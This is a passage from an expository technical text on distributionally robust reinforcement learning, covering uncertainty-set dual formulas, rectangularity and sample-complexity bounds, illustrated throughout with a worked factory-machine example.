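Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, write the same minimum as a maximum over one number α, a result they trace to Iyengar:

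min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′) = max over α of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) min(V(s′), α) − ρ(α − V_min) ],

where V_min is the lowest value of any state and α lies between the lowest and highest values. Capping every value at α can only lower an average. The capped values span a range of α − V_min, so moving probability ρ lowers their average by at most ρ(α − V_min). The bracket is therefore never above the true worst case, whatever α is, and for the right α it is equal to it.

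The best α is always the value of one of the states, so a computer can sort the states by value and check them in turn. In the example, when ρ = 0.1, the best α is 10, which gives 6.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.8. When ρ = 0.6, the best α is 6, which gives 4.8 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.2. The formula averages only over the training distribution, so an agent can estimate it from training samples (the next section covers how many it needs).

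The extra computation is modest for small problems. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar timed standard and robust value iteration on randomly generated problems with ten actions, using χ² sets (described below). Both needed about 150 rounds. The robust version took almost twice as long with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, although Iyengar had not optimized the code.

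### The machine with two radii

Suppose the factory's engineers trust their knowledge of Careful more than their knowledge of Fast. They set the radius to 0.1 for Fast and 0.01 for Careful. A Broken machine is worth 0, so the worst case moves as much probability as possible to Broken, and the robust values are

always Fast: 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 5.26,
always Careful: 0.8/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 7.34.

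Careful is now the better setting. Robust value iteration, starting from a guess of 0, selects Fast for four rounds and Careful from the fifth. By then the estimated value of a working machine is so high that Fast's additional risk outweighs its extra reward of 0.2 per step.

In the training environment, the robust policy is worth 8, 2 below the best value. In the hot hall, the robust policy is still worth 8 if Careful remains safe, while always choosing Fast is worth 5.26. The robust policy is worth at least 7.34 in every environment in the set.

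If both settings have a radius of 0.1, the robust values are 5.26 for Fast and 4.21 for Careful. Fast remains the better choice at any radius the two settings share. Robust planning changed the policy in the first case only because the engineers were less sure about Fast. Theorists often use one radius for every state and action, as Shi and colleagues do, but on this machine a shared radius would lower the guaranteed value without changing the policy.

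### Environments that keep changing

The robust Bellman equation takes a new minimum over the uncertainty set at every step, so its solution also covers an environment whose transition probabilities change from one visit to the next, as long as they stay inside that set. The proof for R-MAX does not hold in such an environment.

This extra protection does not lower the worst-case value of a stationary policy, which treats a state the same way on every visit. Iyengar proves that the worst changing environment is no worse for such a policy than the worst fixed one. The most harmful distribution for a state-action pair depends only on the values of the next states, which are the same at every visit, so changing the distribution between visits does no further harm.

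However, if the test environment is unknown but fixed, a stationary policy may not be the best response. An agent that runs one machine after another in the same hall could count the breakdowns and adjust, but a stationary robust policy does not use such evidence.

### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation is correct only if the choice of worst distribution for one state doesn't restrict the choices for other states. Theorists call this property rectangularity, and it has two common versions.

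In an (s,a)-rectangular set, every state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of permitted distributions, and any combination of one distribution from each set is a permitted environment. At least one optimal policy is then deterministic. In an s-rectangular set, the choices are independent between states, but those for different actions in the same state can depend on one another. For example, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives each state a budget κ that limits the total change to the distributions for all its actions.

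Such a budget makes the worst case milder. Suppose either setting of the machine could have a breakdown rate of up to 0.1. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, both rates can be 0.1 at once, and the best robust value is 5.26, from always choosing Fast. Now suppose the two rates can add up to at most 0.1, and the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between the settings. Its average reward is 0.9. Its chance of a breakdown is at most 0.05 per step, because nature has to fix both rates before the coin lands. The robust value is

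0.9/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 6.21.

No deterministic policy does this well, because nature would use the whole budget on the setting the agent always uses. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain that nature can respond to the agent's action when the set is (s,a)-rectangular, but must choose the dynamics before the agent acts when the set is s-rectangular.

Independence between states makes planning tractable because the computer can find the worst case for one state at a time. An (s,a)-rectangular set with 1,000 state-action pairs and two candidate distributions for each contains 2^1000 environments, but each round of value iteration needs only 1,000 comparisons. If the distribution in one state restricts which distributions are possible in another, the worst cases for the two states may be incompatible, and the computer may have to consider whole environments.

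Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that computing the worst-case value of even one given policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is unrestricted. In that case, the best policies may also have to randomise and remember what happened earlier.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman-style recursion gives the right worst-case values for every choice of rewards.

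### Bad luck in every state at once

The drawback of independence is that the uncertainty set must include environments in which everything goes wrong together. Suppose the machine alternates between day and night shifts of one step each. A faulty heater overheats the hall during either the day shifts or the night shifts, but never both, and choosing Fast on a hot shift breaks the machine with probability 0.1. Starting with a day shift, always choosing Fast has a value of 6.68 if the days are hot and 7.01 if the nights are.

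A rectangular set that contains both of these environments must also contain one in which every shift is hot, where Fast is worth only 5.26. If Fast is the only setting and someone offers a single payment of 6 for the machine, a robust agent will sell, even though running the machine is worth at least 6.68 in both environments that can occur.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that if the uncertainty set is not rectangular, robust value iteration solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The algorithm gives no warning of this substitution, and the resulting policy is too conservative and may perform poorly on new data.

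Estimation errors raise the same problem. If ten estimated probabilities each have a 2.5 percent chance of being too optimistic by more than their radius, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are too optimistic by that much is about one in 10^16. A rectangular set still includes the environment in which all ten are at their limits.

Rectangularity can even contradict what the designer knows for certain. Iyengar gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact color. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion, but under rectangularity the worst case can involve a different urn at each step. At the first step, the worst case is that all 60 other balls are green, so the ball is not green with probability 1/3. At the second, the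 worst case is that all 60 are blue, so a ball known not to be green is red with probability 1/3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a worst-case chance of red of 1/9.

Iyengar considers rectangularity reasonable when uncertainty at different times has different causes. On a road network, a driver takes so long to return to a junction that traffic may well have changed. A data network sends messages much faster than its conditions change, so the assumption of independent choices at every visit fits it less well.

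### Which changes each set permits

The radius limits how far an environment can be from the training environment, but the size of a given change depends on the distance used. Total variation measures how much probability moves between next states. The χ² divergence, as Shi and colleagues define it, is the sum over next states of (p − P)²/P, where P is the training probability and p the new one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, in its usual robust form, is the sum of p ln(p/P). The table shows all three for an increase of 9 percentage points in the machine's breakdown rate.

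| Change in breakdown rate | Total variation | χ² | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0% to 9% | 0.09 | Infinite | Infinite |

For a given radius, a χ² or Kullback–Leibler set allows larger changes to the probabilities of common events than to those of rare ones. It also excludes any next state that has zero probability in training. The training machine never breaks, so such a set around it contains no other environment, however large the radius. The robust value of Fast stays at 10, and the agent is unprepared for the hot hall.

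This can also happen by chance when the agent estimates the training probabilities from samples. If the samples include no breakdowns, the sets around that estimate exclude breakdowns, even if Fast sometimes breaks the machine. Swapping p and P in the Kullback–Leibler formula gives a version, sometimes called Burg entropy, that permits new next states but excludes distributions that give zero probability to any next state that is possible in training.

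Whether a total variation set permits new states depends on how the distance is defined. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, found that earlier papers on learning with these sets used a definition that implicitly excluded states of zero training probability. They prove that the dual formula also holds without this restriction. V_min is then the lowest value of any state, including states that the agent never sees in training. In the machine example, the agent therefore has to know the value of the Broken state.

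A Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability moves. Each move from one state to another counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the states, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose a machine can also become Worn, and the designer places Worn at distance 1 from Working and Broken at distance 10. Starting from the training machine, a radius of 0.1 permits a 10 percent chance of Worn or a 1 percent chance of Broken. Ou and Bi describe this distance as a good substitute where the restriction to states seen in training is a problem. However, the guarantee depends on the distances between states, which someone has to choose.

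Iyengar uses Kullback–Leibler sets as confidence regions, which contain the true training probabilities with a chosen level of confidence and shrink as data accumulates. This makes them suitable for guarding against estimation error. The hotter hall is a different kind of uncertainty, and no number of training samples determines how large a radius it needs. A later section discusses how to choose the radius.

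### Is a robust policy too cautious?

Robust planning is usually criticized for giving up too much reward to guard against environments that will probably never occur. Iyengar measured this trade-off in randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the agent must decide when to stop and collect a reward. With 95 percent Kullback–Leibler confidence regions as the uncertainty sets, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary policy in the estimated environment, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the loss was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. These results were preliminary, and Iyengar calculated the worst-case values over the same uncertainty sets used to compute the robust policy, without testing either policy in a separate changed environment.

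One way to make a robust policy less cautious is to limit how often the environment can deviate from training. The "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Shie Mannor and colleagues proposed in 2012 and Ou and Bi review, allows at most K deviations. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general if the agent cannot react to the deviations. If the agent's and nature's choices can both depend on how many deviations have occurred, the number left can be added to the state, and ordinary backward planning works.

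For example, suppose nature can raise Fast's breakdown rate from 0 to 0.1 on at most K steps. It does the most damage by starting at once, so raising K by one changes the worst-case value from V to 1 + 0.81V. Always choosing Fast is then worth 9.1 when K = 1 and 8.37 when K = 2, and the value approaches 5.26 as K grows. But the agent has to recognize deviations when they occur, which may be hard because it sees nothing unusual on a step when the breakdown rate is raised but the machine keeps working.

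Other coupled sets describe common causes. A patient's genetics, for example, may affect the chance of getting worse in many states of health. In a factor model, a few unknown factors determine all the transition probabilities, so the probabilities cannot all vary freely. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the factor models planners can solve efficiently offer little or no reduction in caution compared with rectangular sets. If rewards do not depend on the next state, a policy's worst-case value over the factor model's set is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. If rewards do depend on the next state, the usual recursion can fail.

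A different reply is that robustness is a form of regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty during learning to prevent overfitting. The dual formula shows the connection. If the most valuable next state has a training probability of at least ρ, the worst average in a total variation ball is

training average − ρ(V_max − V_min),

where V_max is the highest value of any state. For a small enough χ² set with radius ρ, the penalty is √(ρ × variance of the next state's value). A robust agent therefore plans as if it were in the training environment but pays a penalty when its future depends heavily on which state comes next. With ρ = 0 the penalty disappears, so the designer can choose any degree of caution.

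Ho and colleagues describe a more general result from 2021 by Esther Derman and colleagues, who proved that certain s-rectangular problems are equivalent to ordinary ones with two regularisation terms. Planners can therefore solve them almost as fast as ordinary problems. However, the worst-case "probabilities" in this equivalence may be negative or fail to add up to 1, which can make the policy even more cautious. The uncertainty set must also be small. Its maximum radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of states, so the limit for 10,000 states is a tenth of the limit for 100.

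Pessimistic offline algorithms subtract a similar penalty, but theirs shrinks as the logged dataset grows. A robust penalty that allows for a change in the environment has to stay the same size however many training samples the agent collects.

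## Does a robust policy need more data?

An agent that plans robustly still needs training samples to estimate the center of its uncertainty set. Suppose it has a generative model of the training environment. It draws N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities, builds the uncertainty set around the estimate and runs robust value iteration. The sample complexity is the total number of samples, NSA, needed for the resulting policy's robust value to be within ε of the best robust value from every state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

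Learning a robust policy may need more data than ordinary learning because estimating the worst-case average from samples introduces a bias. In the dual formula for total variation, this average is the maximum over α of a bracketed expression. The agent estimates the expression from samples at each α, and the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) handles this bias by requiring the estimates to be accurate for all possible value functions at once. Its bound is larger than the ordinary rate by a factor of S/(1 − γ), and Panaganti and Kalathil could not tell whether the extra factor came from the problem or from their proof.

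### From loose bounds to matching ones

At about the same time, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved an upper bound with an additional ρ² in the denominator. This bound goes to infinity as ρ shrinks to 0, even though the robust problem then becomes the ordinary one, so the bound must be loose for small uncertainty sets. They also proved a lower bound and argued that a robust problem with a large uncertainty set can need fewer samples than the ordinary problem. Their upper and lower bounds were too far apart to settle the question.

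Shi and colleagues closed the gap for total variation sets with upper and lower bounds that agree up to constants and logarithms:

SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × the smaller of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ρ.

The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

| Bound for total variation sets | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (Yang, Zhang and Zhang) | S²A/(ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 16 million |
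| Upper (Panaganti and Kalathil) | S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 4 million |
| Lower, for ρ above 1 − γ (Yang, Zhang and Zhang) | SA(1 − γ)/(ρ⁴ε²) | 64 |
| Upper and lower, for ρ above 1 − γ (Shi and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)²ρε²) | 8,000 |
| Ordinary learning, for comparison | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 40,000 |

Before this result, the number of samples needed for the example was known only to lie between 64 and 4 million, a range that included the ordinary rate. The robust problem in the example needs a fifth as many samples as the ordinary one, and a fiftieth as many if γ = 0.99 and the radius is unchanged. When ρ is below 1 − γ, the two rates are the same, so with total variation sets the robust problem is never harder to learn than the ordinary one.

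As with ordinary learning, the sharper rate does not always give the smaller sample size. With constants and logarithms included, Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem gives about 4 billion samples for the ten-state example, while Shi and colleagues' proof gives about 20 billion. The lower bound also applies only to shortfalls below about 0.005 when γ = 0.9.

### Why a large uncertainty set saves samples

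Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest robust values of any state. Whatever the agent does, nature can move probability ρ to the state with the lowest value, so the worst-case average of the next state's value is at most (1 − ρ)V_max + ρV_min. No reward exceeds 1, so the robust Bellman equation at the best state gives

V_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − ρ)V_max + ρV_min].

Rearranging this gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γρ),

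which is never more than 1/ρ. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the gap is at most 1.82, compared with 10 in the ordinary problem. The factory machine reaches this limit: always choosing Fast has a robust value of 1.82, and a Broken machine is worth 0.

A narrow gap reduces the number of samples needed because an error in the transition probabilities matters only to the extent that the next states differ in value. In the ordinary problem, the variances of the next state's value along a path add up to about 1/(1 − γ)². Shi and colleagues show that the sum is at most about G/(1 − γ) when the gap is G. This replaces one of the three horizon factors in the ordinary rate with G. The other two remain because an estimation error can still affect every step within the horizon.

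The lower bound comes from a pair of environments with a poor state (reward 0) and a good state (reward 1). In the poor state, one of two actions is more likely to reach the good state, by a small amount Δ. Reaching the good state adds about 1/ρ to the return, and the agent faces the same choice for about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so choosing the wrong action lowers the return by about Δ/(ρ(1 − γ)). A loss of ε therefore corresponds to a Δ of about ρ(1 − γ)ε. Both actions reach the good state with a probability close to ρ, so each sample provides evidence of about Δ²/ρ, or ρ(1 − γ)²ε². Telling the actions apart therefore takes about 1/(ρ(1 − γ)²ε²) samples.

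### Cheaper to find, but worth less

Shi and colleagues conclude that with total variation sets, robustness "comes almost for free". It requires little extra data, but it does lower the reward. If both settings of the factory machine have a radius of 0.5, the robust value is 1.82 for Fast and 1.45 for Careful. These values differ by only 0.37, so an agent that may fall short of the best one by ε = 1 can pick either setting without taking any samples. The best robust policy is easy to find partly because the worst-case transitions make all policies nearly as bad as one another.

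A fairer comparison might keep ε in proportion to the gap between the best and worst states. Using the simpler bound 1/ρ, the limit on this gap falls from 10 to 2, so a shortfall of 1 in the ordinary problem corresponds to 0.2 in the robust one. The robust rate is then 8,000/0.04 = 200,000 samples, which is five times the ordinary rate instead of a fifth of it. Even with the same ε in both problems, the robust rate is lower only when ρ exceeds 1 − γ. By then, the robust value of always choosing Fast has dropped by almost half.

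### Why χ² sets can cost much more

The radius of a χ² set can be any positive number, unlike a total variation radius, which cannot exceed 1. For a χ² radius close to 1, Shi and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) on the number of samples. This is one more factor of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), than ordinary learning needs. Ignoring constants, a robust policy therefore needs ten times as many samples when γ = 0.9 and a hundred times as many when γ = 0.99.

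The extra factor comes from rare events. Suppose Fast breaks the machine with probability P in training. The worst case in a total variation set is P + ρ, so an error in the estimate of P carries over unchanged. The worst case in a χ² set is

P + √(ρP(1 − P)),

and when P is small, the square root magnifies the error. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, after 10,000 samples of Fast.

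| Breakdown rate in training | Error in the worst-case rate, total variation | Error in the worst-case rate, χ² with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.53 |

With a χ² uncertainty set, the error hardly shrinks as breakdowns become rarer. Ordinary learning makes small errors on rare events, which reduces the data it needs by a factor of the horizon. Learning with a χ² set loses this reduction.

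For very large sets, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to ρ. A χ² radius of 9,999 lets nature make a next state certain even if its training probability is 1 in 10,000. The agent therefore has to find out whether such states exist, which takes about 10,000 samples of each state-action pair. Shi and colleagues' lower bound for these sets is SAρ/ε², which exceeds the ordinary rate once ρ is above 1/(1 − γ)³, or 1,000 when γ = 0.9.

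The paper's upper bound for any radius ρ is SA(1 + ρ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is far above the lower bound when ρ falls between the two ranges. In the ten-state example with ρ = 10, the upper bound is 4.4 million samples and the lower bound is 400. The figure for the ordinary, non-robust problem is 40,000, which lies between them, so it is unknown whether a χ² set of that size makes learning harder or easier.

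With Kullback–Leibler sets, the amount of data needed also depends on rare events. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound for these sets contains a factor that grows like e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 22,000 when γ = 0.9 and a 44-digit number when γ = 0.99. Yang, Zhang and Zhang showed that this exponential factor is unnecessary. Their bound replaces it with 1/p², where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the training environment.

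### Sets that limit all actions together

All of these results except the dependence on p assume (s,a)-rectangular sets. With s-rectangular sets, the proof has to cover many more policies, because the agent may have to randomise. Yang, Zhang and Zhang's s-rectangular bounds grow with S²A² for total variation and Kullback–Leibler sets and with S²A³ for χ² sets.

Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

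SA/((1 − γ)⁴pε²)

for Kullback–Leibler sets and a family that includes χ² sets. The bound holds for every radius and does not go to infinity as the radius shrinks. However, the factor 1/p can hide a further dependence on the number of states. If some action can lead to any of the S states, p is at most 1/S, and the bound again grows at least with S²A. Some dependence on p seems hard to avoid, because without a lower limit on p, estimates for Kullback–Leibler sets can converge arbitrarily slowly.

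Li, Wang and Si motivate s-rectangular sets with a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. An (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one, even though customers don't know what the shop has ordered. The s-rectangular sets they analyze do not completely rule this out, because they limit the total divergence over all A actions to Aρ but let nature divide it among the actions in any way. An s-rectangular set of this kind contains the whole (s,a)-rectangular set with radius ρ, so comparing the two at the same radius means comparing sets of different sizes.

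### When the agent cares about the long-run average

Some tasks have no natural discount factor and are judged by their long-run average reward per step. If a machine can break down and nobody can repair it, that average is 0, so suppose a mechanic now repairs a Broken machine with probability 0.1 per step. In training, Fast still never breaks the machine and earns an average of 1.

Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for the robust version of this problem. For Kullback–Leibler sets and the family that includes χ² sets, the rate is SAt²/ε², where t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. The ordinary rate is SAt/ε², so with t = 100 the robust bound is a hundred times as large. The uncertainty set must also be small enough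 that every environment in it settles into a single long-run behavior. With a radius of 0.1, the set would include an environment in which the mechanic never repairs the machine, so a machine that started out Broken would stay Broken.

In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (August 2026) established the best possible rate for total variation sets, up to logarithms. Their bounds replace the horizon with the span, which is the total reward the agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. A Broken machine takes 10 steps to repair on average, and each of those steps would have earned 1, so the span in training is H₀ = 10. The span in the robust problem, H_ρ, can be larger or smaller than H₀.

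Preparing for the worst case lowers the best average reward by at most ρH₀. For the repaired machine and a radius of 0.01, this is 0.1. In the worst case Fast breaks the machine with probability 0.01 and the mechanic repairs it with probability 0.09, so the machine works 90 percent of the time and earns an average of 0.9. The number of samples depends on how this loss compares with the shortfall ε that the agent may have:

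| Allowed shortfall | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| ε above about ρH₀ | SA × min(H₀, H_ρ)/ε² |
| ε below about ρH₀ | SA × [min(H₀, H_ρ) + ρH_ρ²]/ε² |

In the first case the agent can ignore the uncertainty set, because some policy that is optimal in training is already within ε of the best robust average. Robust planning can still need fewer samples there if H_ρ is smaller than H₀. In the second case the agent has to plan for the worst case, and the extra term ρH_ρ² can be large. If both spans are 100 and ρ = 0.1, that term is 1,000, and the robust problem needs eleven times as many samples as the ordinary one.

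This is consistent with the finding that total variation sets never make learning harder, because Shi and colleagues use the same radius for every state and action, while Yang, Chen and Chi also allow smaller radii for some of them. The argument that narrows the gap between states works only if nature can move probability ρ after every action. With equal radii, that argument limits H_ρ to 1/ρ, so the extra term is never larger than H_ρ itself. This limit no longer holds if the designer is certain about some transitions and not about others, as the engineers were about Careful and Fast.

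An agent usually does not know either span. Yang, Chen and Chi's second algorithm therefore solves a series of discounted problems with longer and longer horizons, once with the uncertainty set and once without it. It calculates a lower bound on the robust average reward of each resulting policy and returns the policy with the highest bound. In their simulations, the algorithm switched from ordinary to robust policies as ρH₀ grew relative to ε, and the number of samples it needed was within a constant factor of the number needed by an algorithm that knew the spans.

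### Learning a robust policy from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns only from a log of past data depends on which state-action pairs the log covers. Yang, Zhang and Zhang give the example of a hospital that wants a treatment policy but has only another hospital's records. Shi and colleagues prove that if every state-action pair appears in the log, their rates still hold with 1/μ in place of SA, where μ is the rarest pair's share of the log. For total variation sets, they also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

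The factory machine has four state-action pairs, so 1/μ is 4 if they are equally common in the log. If one of them makes up 0.1 percent of the log, 1/μ is 1,000, and the agent needs 250 times as many rows.

In ordinary offline learning, a pessimistic agent needs data only about the best policy's path. A robust agent also needs data about states that this policy never reaches in training, because it may reach them if the transition probabilities change. It may not need data about every action, and in 2023 Jose Blanchet and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called robust partial coverage. A log of the original factory machine's operation doesn't meet the full requirement of data about every action in every state, because it contains no rows about the Broken state.

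## Can a robust policy be learned from the training environment alone?

An agent that collects its own data can visit only the states that the training environment lets it reach. Lu and colleagues prove that this limit can make a robust policy impossible to learn, no matter how many episodes the agent runs or how it explores. The cause is support shift, where the worst-case environment leads to states that the training environment never or almost never reaches.

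### Two factories that look the same in training

Their example has two states, two actions and three steps, and can be adapted to the factory machine with a few changes. A Working machine earns 1 per step and a Broken one earns 0. The agent chooses between a red and a green button, which do nothing to a Working machine but may restart a Broken one. In the first factory, red restarts it with probability p and green with a lower probability q. In the second factory, these probabilities are swapped. Every episode starts with a Working machine, which never breaks in training. The uncertainty set is defined by total variation distance, with a radius ρ no larger than q.

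In the worst case, nature moves probability ρ from Working to Broken at every step. The agent's choice matters only if the machine is Broken at step 2, because a restart after step 3 comes too late to earn anything. Let w be the probability that the agent's policy presses the wrong button at that point. Working backwards gives these robust values:

- At step 3, Working is worth 1 and Broken is worth 0.
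- At step 2, Working is worth 1 + (1 − ρ). Broken is worth p − ρ with the right button and q − ρ with the wrong one.
- At step 1, Working is worth 1 + (1 − ρ)(2 − ρ) + ρ[p − ρ − w(p − q)].

The policy therefore falls short of the best robust value by ρ(p − q)w. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the robust value is 2.79 if the agent always presses the right button and 2.75 if it always presses the wrong one.

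In training, the agent sees the same thing in both factories: a machine that works for three steps and earns 3. Whatever its algorithm, its probability of pressing red on a Broken machine is therefore the same in both. If it presses the wrong button with probability w in the first factory, it does so with probability 1 − w in the second. These probabilities add up to 1 in every episode and to K over K episodes, so in at least one factory they add up to K/2 or more. Regret here is the sum of the shortfalls in robust value, so in that factory it is at least

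ρ(p − q)K/2.

In the example, this is 0.02 per episode, which adds up to 20 after a thousand episodes and 20,000 after a million. No amount of training guarantees a shortfall below 0.02 in both factories.

The loss grows with the length of the episode. Lu and colleagues join H copies of the example into one episode of 3H steps. At the first step of each copy, a Broken machine earns 1 and starts working again, so every copy starts fresh. The agent faces the unknown choice once per copy, and its regret is at least ρ(p − q)HK/2, which grows as ρHK. With 100 copies, the average shortfall in the worse factory is at least 2 per episode, out of a possible 300.

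A generative model removes the difficulty because the agent can query the result of pressing red on a Broken machine. Thirteen queries are enough in this example. The agent concludes that red is the better button if the machine restarts at least ten times, and this rule is wrong less than 5 percent of the time in either factory. A log that covers the Broken state would also work.

### A state that training almost never reaches

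The result also holds when Broken is reachable in training but very rare. Lu and colleagues consider a version in which a Working machine breaks in training with probability 2^(−H) per step. If H is 30, the first breakdown takes about a billion steps on average, or 36 million episodes, and the agent needs several breakdowns to compare the buttons. An ordinary agent can ignore such a rare state, but a robust agent can't, because nature can send the machine there with probability 0.1 at every step.

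In 2022 Dong and colleagues claimed to have an algorithm whose robust regret grows only as √K, provided that the agent can reach every state during training. Lu and colleagues found an error in the proof. The condition is too weak, because the 2^(−H) version satisfies it and the agent would still need a number of episodes exponential in H.

### When there is nothing to learn in the worst state

In the original factory, nobody can repair a Broken machine. The agent never sees this state in training, but it doesn't need to, because every action there is worth 0. Lu and colleagues generalise this into the vanishing minimal value assumption:

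min over s of V⋆_rob(s) = 0,

where V⋆_rob(s) is the best robust value for an episode that starts in state s. In other words, there is a state from which even the best policy earns nothing in the worst case. Rewards are never negative, so it follows that every policy has a lowest robust value of 0 at every step of the episode.

The assumption holds if the environment has fail states, which give no reward and can never be left. It can also hold without fail states. Suppose neither button restarts the broken machine with a probability above 0.1, and ρ is 0.1. Nature can then remove the whole chance of a restart, so the broken state is worthless in the worst case, even though machines sometimes recover in training.

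This assumption helps because the dual formula for the worst-case average in a total variation set depends on V_min, the lowest value of any state, which may belong to a state the agent has never seen. The assumption makes V_min 0, and the agent can estimate the rest of the formula from training samples.

Lu and colleagues give an equivalent description. Nature takes probability ρ from the most valuable next states and sends it to a worthless one, where it contributes nothing to the average. The remaining 1 − ρ stays on next states that training can produce. The worst average over the total variation set is therefore

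(1 − ρ) × the worst average over distributions p with p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/(1 − ρ).

In the earlier example, an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With ρ = 0.1, no probability may grow by a factor of more than 1.11. The worst distribution is then 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222, with an average of 6.44. Multiplying by 1 − ρ = 0.9 gives 5.8, the same as the direct calculation. Distributions in the new set give no probability to next states that are impossible in training, and they cannot make a rare next state common in one step. Over many steps the increases can multiply, but the factors of 1 − ρ cancel them.

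### Learning by interaction

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, combines this simplification with optimism, the principle behind R-MAX. In each episode it works as follows:

1. Estimate the training environment's transition probabilities from all the steps seen so far.
2. Working backwards from the last step, calculate the reward plus the worst-case average for each state and action, with V_min set to 0. Do this twice, once to get an upper estimate and once to get a lower one.
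3. Add a bonus to the upper estimate and subtract it from the lower one. The bonus shrinks as the agent gathers samples of the state-action pair, and it is smaller if the next states have similar values. Cap the upper estimate at the smaller of H and 1/ρ, and raise any negative lower estimate to 0.
4. In each state choose the action with the highest upper estimate, run this policy for one episode in training, and add the new data.

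The lower estimates only help to set the size of the bonus. After K episodes, the algorithm returns one of its K policies at random. With high probability, its robust value is within ε of the best after about

min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε²

episodes. For 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 million episodes when ρ = 0 and 800,000 when ρ = 0.5, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first figure matches the best rate for ordinary learning. The second is lower for the same reason as with a generative model: a large total variation set narrows the gap between the best and worst states. The theorem covers only small shortfalls, up to a constant times the smaller of 1 and 1/(ρH).

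### Which real problems qualify?

The agent cannot check the assumption from its own data. If nothing breaks in training, a factory where Broken machines are beyond repair produces the same data as one where they can be restarted, so someone has to know already whether a restart is possible.

Setting V_min to 0 when it is actually higher is not necessarily dangerous. It can only lower the calculated robust value, which remains a valid lower bound if the estimated probabilities are accurate. In the example with the two buttons, the calculation gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while the policy's true robust value is at least 2.75, even if it always presses the wrong button. However, the agent loses the guarantee that no other policy would do much better.

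Lu and colleagues' application is a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods, and the shop pays for placing orders, holding stock and keeping customers waiting. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of the cost to the highest possible cost. If the backlog passes a threshold B, the shop enters a fail state and incurs the highest cost for the rest of the episode. The distribution of demand in the test environment may differ from the one in training by a total variation distance of up to ρ. Once the shop has placed its order, the next stock level depends only on demand, so the distribution of that level also changes by at most ρ.

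With a stock capacity I and a maximum order Q, (I + B)Q replaces SA in the bound. Suppose I = 100, B = 20, Q = 50, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and an episode is a year of monthly orders. The bound is then 864 million years of experience before constants and logarithms, which only a simulator could supply. But it is often easy to start a simulated shop at any stock level, which gives the agent a generative model and makes the assumption unnecessary.

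The fail state is also a modeling choice. A real shop with a large backlog would stay open, and its managers would still have decisions to make. Lu and colleagues describe the fail state as covering exceptional conditions that the model does not follow in detail. The learned policy may help the shop avoid those conditions, but it gives no guidance on what to do once they occur.

The assumption is more natural in a game that ends when the player loses, or in a task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal that is unreachable from some states. It fits poorly when a robust policy is valuable because it can recover, for example when a car starts to skid on ice that it never encountered in training. Permanent traps make exploration dangerous, but here they make robust learning easier because the agent has nothing to learn about escaping from them.

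### Other ways to make the missing states learnable

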